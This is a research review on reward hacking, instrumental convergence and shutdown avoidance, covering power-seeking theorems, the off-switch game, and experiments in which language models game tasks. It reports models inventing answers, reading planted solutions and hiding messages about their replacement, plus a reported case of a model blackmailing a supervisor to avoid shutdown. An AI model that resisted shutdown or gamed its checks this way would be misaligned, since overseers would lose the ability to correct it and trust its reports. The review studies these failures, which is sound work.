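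Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much improvement a developer can count on. If the correlation under the reference policy is r, the true reward improves by at least

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

where P is the gain in the proxy and χ² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. Improvements and gains are in standard deviations. Suppose that r is 0.9 and P is 1. If χ² is 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.46. If χ² is 10, the bound is −0.41, so the developer can no longer be sure of any improvement. The theorem gives no guarantee at all once the system does things that the reference policy never does. An AI that is supposed to discover a treatment no doctor has thought of will probably have to do such things.

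### What the theorems leave of the optimistic case

A measure that tracks people's wishes in ordinary conditions can stop tracking them when a system optimises it hard enough. This contradicts a premise of the optimistic case and undermines any argument that moves directly from greater capability to better outcomes.

The theorems apply to systems that maximise a proxy, and a trained model may not do so, so they don't refute the claim that a model can acquire good aims from human writing. Maier and colleagues stress that training never produces a model that satisfies its objective perfectly. They treat this as a further source of error, but it also means that real models don't fully meet the assumptions of the most alarming results. Experiments are needed to find out how far trained models over-optimise in practice.

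The mathematics largely supports Garriga-Alonso's argument that developers can notice failures and correct them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular correction turns a guaranteed loss into a gain, but only if people can see what the proxy omits, they can react in time, and the machine lets them change its goal.

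## Whether capable agents seek power whatever their goal

People can correct a machine's faulty goal only if the machine lets them, and even a harmless goal can give it a reason not to. Suppose the clinic's manager notices that the booking system has put two patients in the same slot, and tries to switch it off while 40 appointments are still empty. The system's goal is to fill appointments, and it can't fill any of the 40 once it is off. Judged by that goal alone, it should keep the manager away from the off switch. The manager wouldn't want this, but didn't think to mention the switch when setting the goal.

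The thesis of instrumental convergence implies that this reasoning applies to nearly any goal. If it does, good intentions give little protection against power-seeking. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how widely the reasoning applies.

### Chess robots and paperclips

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. He described several "drives", tendencies that an advanced system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) was a chess robot that resists being turned off, which it can do without any fear of death. Omohundro (2016) explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess will play none if someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that.

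Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form, in which many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain sub-goals because they are so widely useful. He proposed five:

- **Survival.** An agent can usually do more for its goal if it is still around.
- **Keeping the same final goal.** An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if someone gives it a different goal tomorrow.
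- **Better reasoning and information.** These improve its decisions.
- **Better technology.** This lets it get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for most projects.

A modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to stop. The example assumes that checking has no downside and that the agent maximises its expected success. Even a slight preference for leaving things alone would eventually stop it.

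Bostrom qualifies his own list more than people who cite it tend to. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after it settles on a rock and has less use for it. An agent might adopt a new goal so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. And an agent with equally strong rivals may find that gathering resources uses up more than it brings in. His most alarming conclusions therefore concern an agent that is far ahead of everyone else.

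He also gives a warning that applies directly to the amplification argument. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare for years because that was the best way to get more digits. Once it had a better way, its behaviour would take "a sinister turn". People who had watched it behave well would have learned about its circumstances but very little about its goal.

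### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. For example, suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and settle permanently in any of three others, A, B or C. Its goal gives the four outcomes rewards of 9, 6, 4 and 1, but we don't know which outcome gets which.

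There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. In 6 of them the 9 goes to shutdown, and in the other 18 it goes to A, B or C. An agent that always picks the best outcome therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases, even if its goals include no wish to survive. The count is the same for any four different rewards, so if someone assigns them at random, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is 3/4. If staying on kept 999 outcomes available, that probability would be 99.9%.

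Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments of this kind, at least half of the ways of reassigning any set of rewards favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a toy environment much like the one above. They suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

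Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state s by averaging, over many possible reward functions R, how well an agent could do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot affect. If each reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in whichever of two outcomes it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards drawn at random.

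The theorem counts every reassignment of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify a good reward. They add that a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify. The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that maximises only its reward at the next step gains nothing from options it would reach later.

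Another assumption is that shutdown is a single state in which nothing further happens. This assumption fits a video game better than a clinic. If the manager switches the booking system off, the receptionists might fill the empty slots by telephone that afternoon, or they might forget. A system whose goal was to help patients would treat those outcomes very differently, and might let the receptionists take over if they were better at the job.

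Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to trained systems that fall short of optimal, but they don't prove it. They also only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when an agent that seeks power in their sense will disempower anyone else.

### What random desires make likely

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to spend the morning acquiring resources.

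Gallow asks what a perfectly rational superintelligence would do if its desires were random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance and how much the agent wants one outcome is no evidence of how much it wants another. In a single choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. The figure in the small case was 3/4 because the agent there chooses between one outcome and the best of three. Gallow finds the same bias towards choices that allow more choices later, and also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's desires.

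The last of these matters most to people who want to correct an AI system, because retraining may change what the system wants. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose either *a* or *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. It compares three outcomes according to its present desires: keeping them and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. But an agent could resist retraining even if accepting it would not be irrational, so this would not make retraining safe.

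A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines an agent with random desires that can either end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, the agent will probably play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing. Few real dangers work like this, but the example shows that whether such an agent protects itself depends on the details of its situation.

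Gallow concludes that these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. They are not always small, and an agent with enough choices ahead of it is extremely likely to keep them open. But the argument lacks a link between such choices and harm to people. For instance, removing humanity might give an agent fewer decisions to make, because other agents constantly force decisions on it. A bias can also make an act more likely while leaving it unlikely overall. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

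### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that the argument for catastrophe tends to run together:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents will probably pursue it.
3. They will probably pursue it so far that, if they succeed, they will permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

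Thorstad says that money would help him with many things, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most of us pursue money to some extent, but few of us rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. An argument that agents will pursue something useful to some extent therefore gives little support to the claim that they will try to take over the world. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts that even the first of these claims is secure, because it relies on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and the existing accounts don't support the frightening conclusions.

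Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish the third claim either. The theorem shows that agents tend to avoid shutdown. That would make a hostile agent harder to stop, but it doesn't show that agents will be hostile, because an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals might have a harmless goal, such as saving the whales.

He also shows how much depends on counting outcomes. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave but where it can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep. If the real world offers 3 outcomes and Dreamland offers 97, an agent with random rewards will choose Dreamland 97% of the time. If real agents would do this, the danger is easy to remove. If they would instead notice that life in Dreamland is much the same as being off, the number of outcomes on each side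 is little help in predicting what they will do.

This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting, but it doesn't apply to the clinic case, where the reason to resist came from the goal itself. A system whose goal is to fill appointments gains nothing from Dreamland, however many sheep there are.

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the idea that an agent could easily have had different values. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four numbers, a crime comes out on top in 18 of the 24 arrangements, just as staying on did in the small case. This doesn't mean Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his genes and upbringing made some arrangements far more likely than others. He argues that even imperfect training should do the same for an AI.

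He is right that the results for random goals don't automatically carry over to trained agents. A training process that instils mostly good values makes catastrophe much less likely than a random draw would. Thorstad adds that an agent can be slightly misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it values people drinking green tea a little too much. But an agent can resist correction even when its goal is close to the intended one. The clinic's system had the goal its manager intended, except for a limit that the manager took for granted.

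In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede that the force of instrumental convergence is unsettled, and claim only that it lowers the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points. One critic had pointed out that countries seek power without destroying one another. They reply that countries deter one another because each can inflict serious damage, but people may be unable to deter an AI far more powerful than they are. They also argue that an AI's desire for survival or power is more likely to lead to disaster if people constantly replace AI systems, take the products of their work and frustrate their goals.

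### When an agent's options can be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partially defends the thesis. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and cares about some outcomes more than others. He otherwise treats its goal as unknown, ruling out no pattern of utilities and assuming that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal.

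In Tarsney's simplest sense, one position is more powerful than another if it offers an agent every lottery the other does and at least one more, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits the definition of a more powerful position, because an agent that is still running can usually get the result of being off by doing nothing. So does free information, because the agent can always ignore it.

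These results are true and not very surprising, as Tarsney acknowledges. They apply only when one option includes everything the other offers, and most real choices involve giving up one thing to get another. He shows that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will do.

His proof depends on an example that we can restate as a lottery for a job. Four candidates have one ticket each. The agent can either remove one candidate, which leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each, or give one candidate two extra tickets, which raises that candidate's chance to 3/6 and lowers the others' to 1/6 each.

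| What the agent wants | Value of striking out a name | Value of adding two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone but one hated candidate | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one favourite candidate | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants enough power to bring about the best. In many ordinary decisions, we can't tell which option gives an agent more of the power it will want unless we know which kind of agent it is, so we can't use the thesis to predict its choice.

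It becomes more useful when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Every agent in Tarsney's model would like that at least as much as any other position, but whether it tries to gain such power depends on its present prospects. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent whose present prospects are worth 0.9 will make the attempt only if the chance of failure is below 10%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.2 will accept any chance below 80%. This supports what Cappelen and colleagues say about hostile treatment, because an agent that expects little from cooperation loses little if its attempt fails.

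The prediction therefore depends partly on the state of the world. Instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents will do if none can hope to dominate and a failed attempt would have severe consequences, but it is more useful if one system is far ahead of everyone else. The amplification argument's claim that greater capability brings better outcomes is weakest in the second case, because greater capability puts such power within reach.

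Even then, one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and peppers, but each would go along with anything another friend suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody suffers. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. So an AI that wants what people want, or defers to them when it wants something else, could be very powerful without disempowering anyone.

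### Giving the machine a reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) suggests building a machine that aims at what a person wants while remaining unsure what that is. The machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, because someone reaching for the switch would give it evidence that its plan is bad.

Suppose the clinic's system could move 200 routine patients to evening appointments. It assigns a 0.6 probability to this being worth +10 to the manager and a 0.4 probability to it being worth −20, perhaps because the nurses would resign. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the manager stop it. Assume for now that the manager knows whether the plan is good.

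| What the system does | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to the manager | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Deferring is best because the manager lets good plans through and stops bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the machine's incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

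where U is what the plan is worth to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person lets it go ahead. Here Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. They prove that Δ is never negative if the person always makes the right choice, and that it is positive as long as the machine thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. The machine gains only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning had an even chance of stopping the plan, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the system would do better to switch itself off.

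The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the manager gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This value is still 4.6 at an error rate of 10%, but above about 43% it is negative, and the system should switch itself off instead of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

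Overconfidence is a greater danger. Suppose the facts are the same but the system wrongly puts the probability that the plan is good at 0.99. It now values going ahead at 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7 and deferring to a perfect manager at 9.9. The incentive to defer is only 0.2, and an error rate of just over 2% is enough to remove it. If the manager errs 5% of the time, the system will go ahead without asking, because by its own estimate this protects the manager from a mistake. The true average value of going ahead is −2, while deferring would have been worth 5.3.

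For a machine whose uncertainty about the plan follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

π′ measures how much more readily the person allows a plan as it gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the person is discerning. It has less reason to defer when it expects a large gain or loss and thinks the person will often overrule it.

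Developers can't make the machine as unsure as possible, because it would keep stopping to ask and be little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness rises more steeply when the machine has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, in which a machine that is too certain may not defer to an irrational person and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to help.

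The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the same reward, but the machine can't observe the reward and has to learn about it from what the person does. This suits the amplification argument because it makes accepting correction part of serving the person's intention.

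Optimists expect AI systems to understand people better and better. But as a system becomes more certain of what people want, it has less to learn from their decision to switch it off, and so less reason to leave the off switch alone. This does little harm if its certainty is justified. If the system is confidently wrong about something people rarely mention, though, it has the least reason to leave the switch alone just when people need the switch most. Better understanding therefore helps only if the system's confidence matches its accuracy. Even a system that knew exactly what people valued could be wrong about the facts, so people would still have a use for the switch.

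The model also leaves out ways a machine could get around the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information in the game. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, get the information it wanted from them and then decide for itself. A machine could also describe its plan so favourably that the manager approves it, as Alice's assistant did with her diet.

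Most importantly, the game assumes a machine whose goal is to give people what they want. Soares doubts that a machine would have this goal, Pope expects that it would, and the game includes no method for training it. A system that only wanted to fill appointments could be very unsure what the manager wanted and still have no reason to find out.

### From possible agents to trained ones

The theory weakens the amplification argument by showing that a harmless goal is not automatically safe. "Fill the appointments" and "fill the appointments, and stop when I say so" express the same good intention, but only the second gives a capable agent a clear reason to stop when told. People who expect to correct mistakes as they go are relying on the second goal, even if they never state it. An optimist can answer that a system which understands unstated limits will understand this one too, but the system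 must also give the limit enough weight to stop when it could achieve more by continuing.

The theorems don't establish how often trained models will resist shutdown, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers reward models for doing as people ask, which should make acceptance of shutdown far more common than in a random draw. They also reward models for finishing difficult tasks, which could make it less common. It is also not obvious that a trained model maximises anything. A model that handles a short request and then stops has little to gain from avoiding shutdown, while an agent that works for months towards a distant target is closer to what the theorems assume.

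A model could also resist shutdown by imitating the many characters in its pretraining data who fight to stay alive, without working out that survival would serve its goal. Cappelen and colleagues report that a version of Claude blackmailed its supervisor in a test to avoid shutdown, but the behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. If the model was imitating characters, developers might fix the problem with better examples of how an AI should behave. But if it was reasoning from its goal, the resistance could return with any new task that shutdown would interrupt.

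## Experiments on models that follow the letter of a task

The theorems on proxies do not establish how often trained language models exploit a faulty measure. Some researchers have studied this by tracking how a model's answers change as optimisation raises a score. Others give a finished model a task with a loophole and record whether the model uses it. A model that does may have misunderstood what the person wanted, understood but done something else, or reasonably interpreted an unclear task. The second case should worry optimists most, because better understanding would not have prevented it.

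### A score that rises while the answers get worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before the reward model's scores become misleading. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict the large model's choices, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The proxy score, given by the smaller models, kept rising, while the large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and then fell.

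They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and software returns the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain R in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

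Here α reflects the early benefit of optimising and β how quickly that benefit wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. It returns to its starting point when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

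Some of the findings are encouraging. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, and a language model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger simulated judge and found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In the simplest form of this law, going from a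 thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy can overrate every answer and still rank them correctly, so the rise and fall is not inevitable.

The main limitation of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that its simulated judge is right by definition. A person may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and then the label misrepresents what the person wants. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this further source of error. The experiment also reveals little about the language model's understanding, because nobody tested whether the model could tell that its answers were getting worse.

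### Eight settings with a loophole

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested finished models. The table lists what they counted as gaming in each of eight settings.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
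| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends replacing the assistant, more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, on harder problems |
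| Multiple choice, known score | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score well |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | Choosing an objectionable action that earns a high reward |

In the data-entry setting, an agent has to complete several short tasks and save the answers. It knows that a program will loosely check only that each answer is present and in the right format. One task is to summarise an article, but the file that should contain the article is empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this, read the checking program, and made up a summary.

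In the customer-service setting, a chatbot has instructions to end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. If it leaves out the link in 30% of conversations with angry customers and 10% of those with friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 20%. A negative difference counts as zero, so chance alone can make the average rate positive. A chatbot that forgot the link at random in 10% of conversations would average about 1.7% over 100 conversations of each kind. A chatbot might also leave out the link from tact, since asking a furious customer for a rating can make things worse.

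Every frontier model in the study gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The other models included o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models came out in 2025, and by late 2026 their developers had released newer generations.

The settings differ in how clearly they show that a model failed to act on an intention. Nobody who asks for a summary wants one of an article that isn't there, and a model that records a colleague's sale as its own can hardly have misread its job. The coding settings are less clear, because a person who asks for code that passes the tests has, in a sense, asked for code that passes the faulty test too. In the multiple-choice setting with a known score, the model might reasonably conclude that the questioner wants points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues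 accept that some ambiguity may remain, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task. This is good evidence that a model can find the intended reading, but weaker evidence that the other models found it and ignored it.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four open models trained by reinforcement learning with their versions from before that training. The later version gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate of gaming roughly quadrupled in the coding settings (a 301% increase) and rose by 43% elsewhere.

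The difference makes sense because developers had trained all these models on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such checks are narrow because they reward a correct final answer however the model reached it. The comparison does not establish whether the models had earned rewards for gaming during training or had picked up a style of reasoning that leads to it. Some of the increase may also come from greater ability, since the earlier versions sometimes struggled with the data-entry task and an agent has to be able to save answers before it can save invented ones.

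Wang and Huang model an agent influenced by both an evaluation and a person's real aim, where λ measures how strongly the evaluation influences the agent. Reinforcement learning appears to raise λ, particularly on tasks that resemble those used in training. This is a problem for optimists who rely on what models absorb from human writing.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models themselves so they could see what reinforcement learning changed. They adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid, into text for language models to play. In some of the puzzles, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward alone.

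Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 points of observed reward in a boat-race puzzle and almost no hidden reward. They had learned to step on and off a single square instead of completing laps, much like OpenAI's boat ten years earlier. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed a similar failure in another puzzle but didn't prevent it. A model's grasp of language therefore doesn't stop it from gaming its reward when that reward is almost its only guide to the task. However, the models weren't told what the race was for, so they weren't disregarding a stated intention.

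### Safe behaviour by accident

Çağatan and Zhao also tested four models without further training: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B. In one puzzle, one square may switch the agent off, and a safe agent neither avoids the square nor disables it. The Thinking version of Qwen3, which reasons at length before acting, earned nearly the highest possible hidden reward, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. It walked straight onto the square, and when the puzzle switched it off, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought that the model accepted being switched off.

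Some of the bad behaviour was accidental too. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares and earned 9.4 points of observed reward, while Qwen3 Thinking completed laps and earned 24.1. GPT-5-mini was not giving up laps to earn more reward, since completing them would have earned it more. In another puzzle, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. All four models tended to take the shortcut either way, whereas a model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided it when the supervisor was present.

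The prompts deliberately left out the purpose of each puzzle, so ambiguity is an obvious explanation. To test it, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3 Thinking, which had no such instruction. They conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem, but it mattered a good deal, since adding that one sentence closed more than half of the gap between the two versions. The rest of the gap looks more like poor play than disregard for the instruction, because Qwen3 Instruct still earned less observed reward too.

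The gridworlds are therefore better evidence about misunderstanding and unclear tasks than about models that know what people want and do something else. They also show why testers need to read a model's reasoning, when available, before calling its behaviour safe or unsafe.

### Harder tasks, memory and longer reasoning

It is often hard to tell afterwards whether a model has gamed a task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this difficulty by planting the loopholes themselves and having software record when a model used one. The models played text games such as Wordle with access to a computer's files. One file might contain the answer, or the game's code might have a bug that let the player break the rules. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or add to them.

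The gaming rate averaged 17% across 12 models and 21 games, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. It also depended heavily on the kind of loophole, as models exploited planted bugs in 35% of runs but interfered with an opponent's instructions in only 4%.

Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also played three of the games at different levels of difficulty. In Wordle, for instance, the researchers cut the number of guesses from six to two. Most of the models gamed the tasks more as the difficulty increased. This is a problem for people who want to delegate difficult work, because they are often least able to check the tasks they find hardest.

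Three models then played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before they used the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call gaming "addictive", but there are simpler explanations. A model that has found the file no longer needs to look for it. Runs may also differ from the start. If half the runs always use the file and half never do, models use it in 100% of games that follow an earlier use and 50% of games overall, although no run has changed its behaviour. In either case, an agent with a memory can use a loophole many times after finding it once.

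Longer reasoning might lead a model to decide against cheating, or help it find a way to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much six models could reason, and all six gamed their tasks more with high reasoning than with low. The effect was weak, and for three of the six the margins of error overlapped. Each model also had at least one scenario in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales scenario, it reduced gaming by the Claude models but increased it for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no reasoning, the Claude models gamed at least as often as with high reasoning. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't reliably make a model do what the person meant.

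Roth and colleagues' games leave more room for innocent explanations than the data-entry task does. The researchers gave the model access to the files and often promised rewards for winning quickly, but didn't say that any file was off limits. They left this unclear on purpose because real instructions are unclear in the same way. They also accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity. Some of the models' written reasoning is harder to excuse. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, o3 wrote that it could cheat by ignoring the rules for a while. In one game of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a bug because using it would break the rules, but then went on looking for where the computer stored the secret word.

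### Telling the model not to

If unclear tasks cause most gaming, clearer instructions should stop it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested two changes to the instructions. When they told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Many of the models may have assumed they had to submit something. Giving models a similar alternative to gaming worked less well in the coding settings. The second change, prohibiting the specific exploit in each setting, reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed anyway. The prohibition nearly eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on coding.

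*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, varied how much the instructions revealed. It used 89 realistic programming and computer tasks, with the solution and tests left in a folder where the agent could find them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the folder's solution or tests.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
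|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Don't exploit any leaked information | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

For every model except Gemini, a general warning roughly halved gaming and a specific prohibition nearly eliminated it. Much of the gaming in the first row may therefore reflect uncertainty about what was allowed. The researchers describe a note in the folder as telling agents to stay out, but its text only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user and offered to start again without them. The software counts this as gaming, although the user had a chance to object.

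These results help the optimists less than they might seem to, because people can only forbid a loophole by name if they know about it. The general warning is the most relevant row for limits that nobody states, and its best rate was still about one run in eight. Even a specific prohibition can fail if a model takes it too literally. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

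Warnings can also fail because the model has to judge what they cover. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build programs that predict values from tables of data. In one task, the same sources, such as users or devices, appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can score well by looking up each source's earlier values, but this fails on new sources. AI judges classed 57% of all runs as gaming. A rule that warned against this kind of leakage lowered the rate only from 60% to 54%.

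The runs without the rule are weak evidence of disregard for the user, because the agents had instructions to get the best score on the public test, and an analyst who was never told about new sources might well use the old ones. The runs with the rule are stronger evidence, as is some of what the agents wrote. In runs that the judges agreed were gaming, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of its method 35% of the time and submitted the result anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 1% of the time and presented the shortcut as a success in 78% of runs. An agent can recognise a shortcut without seeing anything wrong with it, so a better grasp of the purpose might help DeepSeek more than Claude.

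### Whether the tests invite gaming

Researchers who plant an answer file or a faulty test may be creating the behaviour they report. A model might assume that an odd file is part of the puzzle, especially if it recognises that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues seldom saw models mention this possibility, but they could read at best a summary of most models' reasoning.

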